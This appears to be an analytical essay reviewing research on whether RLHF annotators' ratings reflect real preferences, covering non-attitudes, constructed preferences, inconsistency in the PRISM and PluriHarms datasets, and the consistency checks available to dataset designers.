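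If everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses at random, 13 matches in 20 mean that only 30 per cent had a fixed opinion, because half of the other 70 per cent would match by luck. A quarter of the guessers would take the same side in all three interviews. More than a third of the people who never changed sides would then have been guessing, so two or three repeats are weak evidence of whether any one person has a fixed opinion.

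Vague questions could also produce unstable answers from people who do have opinions. Converse replied that people whose other remarks showed an interest in a topic answered the same questions much more consistently. That supports the idea of non-attitudes, although people who follow a topic may be better at interpreting vague questions.

Annotators have an easier task than Converse's respondents in one respect, because they can read both replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and expect non-attitudes mainly when annotators judge abstract or unfamiliar matters, or outputs they have no reason to care about.

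### Preferences built while answering

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire best describes how people make complex and unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a job or a medical treatment.

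Lichtenstein and Slovic found conflicts between the gambles people chose and the prices they put on them. In another experiment, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in a figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they look for a reason they can defend, such as saving more lives, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

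When two ways of asking produce conflicting answers, neither answer is obviously the true preference. Economists eventually eliminated the conflicts between choices and prices, but only in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. People in those markets may have discovered a preference they already had, or learned to form one.

A constructed preference can still be worth having, because it draws on things the person cares about. Slovic cites a proposal that designers of surveys on environmental values should help respondents build a value they can defend, as architects would, rather than dig for an existing one, as archaeologists would. A developer following this advice would ask annotators to consider accuracy, tone and length before they choose.

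### A greeting, a factual error and a political reply

One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The user had said hello, and the model had asked how it could help. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they cannot think of a preference that would produce such ratings. But PRISM participants rated up to four outputs together, so the annotator may have judged the greeting against the others shown, such as a livelier reply one time and a broken one another. The ratings would then be partly a product of the rating format.

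Nearly everyone prefers correct replies, but annotators don't always know which replies are correct. If a reply names the wrong president, an annotator who knows the right one will reject it every time. An annotator who doesn't know may accept it one day and reject it the next. This second annotator has a firm preference for correct replies and lacks only the fact, even though the changing answers look like a non-attitude.

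Ghafouri and colleagues attribute seven of eight inconsistent ratings of factual content to non-attitudes. In one case, a person rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching (a treasure-hunting game) 89 and then 15. Ignorance or carelessness would explain the change at least as well. The difference matters because a developer can help an ignorant annotator by supplying a reliable source, but can only discard a non-attitude.

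Politically contested replies are harder still. When a model declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, one annotator rated the reply 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. When another model agreed with a user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, the same annotator rated the reply 63 and 85. The researchers classify this as a genuine preference that has not yet settled.

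The two cases are hard to distinguish clearly. The second annotator may have had a firm opinion about insurrections but never considered whether an AI model should agree with users about them. A single rating cannot separate an opinion about the topic from an opinion about how the model should respond.

### The argument against taking answers at face value

Ghafouri and colleagues' argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

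1. RLHF treats each answer as a measurement of a preference that the annotator has.
2. People often answer without a settled preference, or understand the question differently from its designer.
3. This is most common in unfamiliar judgements about values, which matter most for alignment.
4. No method of combining answers can recover a preference that nobody had.
5. Consistency checks can show which answers are likely to contain a preference.

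**Conclusion:** Developers should check what the answers measure before, or at least while, they improve their methods of combining them.

The first premise is closer to how developers talk about the data than to the mathematics. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the share of people who choose each output. Suppose half the annotators choose the warm reply 75 per cent of the time and the other half guess. The warm reply then gets 62.5 per cent of the choices, and its lead in score is 0.51, down from the 1.10 it would have if all the annotators chose like the first half. The guesses make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it.

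Strong evidence from surveys supports the second premise, but there is less evidence for AI outputs. The third premise is plausible, partly because developers use preference data for questions without a right answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the example of choosing the better of two poems. People can weigh different qualities on different days when they answer such questions.

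The fourth premise is true, but it does limited harm if people without preferences guess evenly among the options. It matters more if their answers lean in one direction, which Ghafouri and colleagues say happens in their data.

### Inconsistency in two datasets

Researchers looked at PRISM, in which people rated replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

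| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and annotators are supposed to rate different replies differently. The overall rate is also uncertain, because an appendix using the same similarity cutoff gives a different rate, 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs, with no explanation for the difference.

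The pairs of ratings in PluriHarms came from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those seven, the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic version. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings came from people who rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

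The stricter comparisons are more convincing. In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all the same, yet the ratings differed by 35 points on average. The researchers attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to the instrument and one to an unsettled genuine preference. Since they selected only pairs with different ratings, the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. They also based their classifications partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes.

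PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that were meant to be equivalent, but a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. In one pair, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. The average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the group's average as well as individual ratings. In another pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2 per cent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were close, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

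The software prompts were not quite equivalent, though. One asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them". The other left out this condition and asked for detailed steps, so an annotator could reasonably consider it more harmful.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

To find out whether inconsistency affects group results, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into topics, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person and topic:

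inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the topic / variance expected among random prompts that the same person rated

An inconsistency score near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a topic as across topics. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the others. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

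The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. If the halves are the same size and rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not by the more than 13 points stated in the study's abstract.

The study also reports that removing these annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority vote, using a rating of 50 as the cutoff. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. The researchers do not compare removing these annotators with removing annotators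 at random, which would also flip some close verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency can also make annotators look more consistent because they pay less attention to differences within a topic. A careful annotator might rate three prompts about cruelty to animals 20, 50 and 80 because they differ in severity, and use a similar range for other topics. This annotator's inconsistency would be about 1. Another annotator who gives everything about cruelty 90 and everything about privacy 30 would score close to 0. If people who judge by topic also tend to give alarming topics very high ratings, that could explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

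### A small test of rewording

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of prompts adapted from PluriHarms. The prompts in each pair were supposed to differ only in wording. The mean rating shifted between versions by an average of 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. The two pairs included the one about software weaknesses, so part of the shift may reflect a real difference between the requests.

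The figures also seem inconsistent. About 13 per cent of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. But the reported standard deviation between the two shifts, 11.5, implies that the average shift for one pair was about 26 points or more. Even if two people had moved from one end of the scale to the other and everyone else had moved 14 points in the same direction, the average shift would have been only about 25. The survey is a reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence of how strongly wording affects ratings.

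### Replies to the argument

Someone whose answers vary may still have a weak preference. A person who chooses the warm reply 75 per cent of the time prefers it, but their answers to two identical queries will match only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If someone guesses, their answers will match 50 per cent of the time. Over 20 repeated queries, the expected number of matches is 12.5 for the first person and 10 for the guesser, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

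Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be defensible. They add that a model of random choice doesn't distinguish weak preferences from guesses, or from answers that depend on the wording or order of the query. Guesses mostly cancel out, but a reward model can learn to favour whatever wording swayed the annotators.

They also accept that people probably judge clear differences in quality consistently. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* only partly support this, because people still changed their choice in about a quarter of the cases where they had called one output much better.

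Another reply is that inconsistent annotators are not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reject this, saying the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no figures at that point. They concede that no one yet knows how common the problem is, how much it affects trained models, or whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

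The most serious objection to removing inconsistent annotators is that it may also remove their views. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so removing them makes the group stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted inconsistency. The filter is therefore less likely to exclude a particular demographic group, but it could still exclude permissive people from every group. The researchers treat the permissive ratings as a bias, but their data cannot rule out that the ratings are sincere.

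Whether removal is justified also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a model's behaviour only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and filtering them by consistency could leave a sample that is neither. On this view, annotators can also settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer, so a preference formed on the spot may still count, as a vote does when the voter has changed their mind.

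### Checks that a designer can run

A designer can test the answers in four ways:

| Check | What the designer does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Asks the same query again later | Non-attitudes, carelessness or weak preferences |
| Reword | Asks an equivalent query in different words | Preferences constructed from the wording |
| Reorder | Swaps the positions of the outputs | Shortcuts, such as favouring the first output |
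| Compare groups | Tests whether a question relates to other questions in the same way in each group | Groups that understand the question differently |

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's queries, with at least 20 other queries between the original and the repeat, and using 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents an answer, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 answers would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. That many repeats per person can identify people who answer almost at random, but it is too few for finer distinctions. Suppose a developer repeats 16 choices and keeps only people who match their earlier answers at least 12 times. About 4 per cent of guessers would pass, but 37 per cent of people whose long-run rate of matching is 75 per cent would fail.

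Rewording requires more care because a new question can change what people judge, as in the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, which makes it a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is debatable, since a cruel reply can be harmful without being dangerous. Showing the two versions to different annotators requires no extra answers, but it shows only whether the group's ratings shift. To find out who is sensitive to the wording, the designer has to show the same people both versions some days apart.

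Researchers can compare groups of annotators to test measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group. Suppose younger and older annotators give a set of replies the same ratings for accuracy, clarity and completeness, but the older annotators rate them two points higher for helpfulness. The two groups may understand "helpful" differently, or they may agree on its meaning while the older annotators value something that the other three questions missed, such as politeness. The comparison can identify which question to investigate, but it cannot determine why the ratings differ.

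None of these checks will catch an annotator who consistently misreads the criterion, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Swapping the outputs or repeating the query won't expose the misreading, and neither will a new wording that still suggests informativeness. Comparing groups won't reveal it if only a few people in each group share it, or if everyone does. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria, at least for important datasets. The designer could show an annotator an informative but cold reply and a comforting but vague one, and ask which is more helpful and why.

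Instructions can also make answers consistent without making them reflect the annotators' own preferences. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. It finds that RLHF falls short of established survey standards for showing what a question measures, defining whose opinions the answers represent, and combining and interpreting those answers. RLHF is also content moderation because developers use it to decide which outputs a model may give, and they tell annotators in advance what good behaviour is. Annotators who follow such instructions closely could pass every consistency check while reporting the developer's preferences. After reading OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, D'Alonzo and colleagues concluded that current disclosures about RLHF do not give outsiders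 enough information to judge how well deployed systems reflect different people's values.
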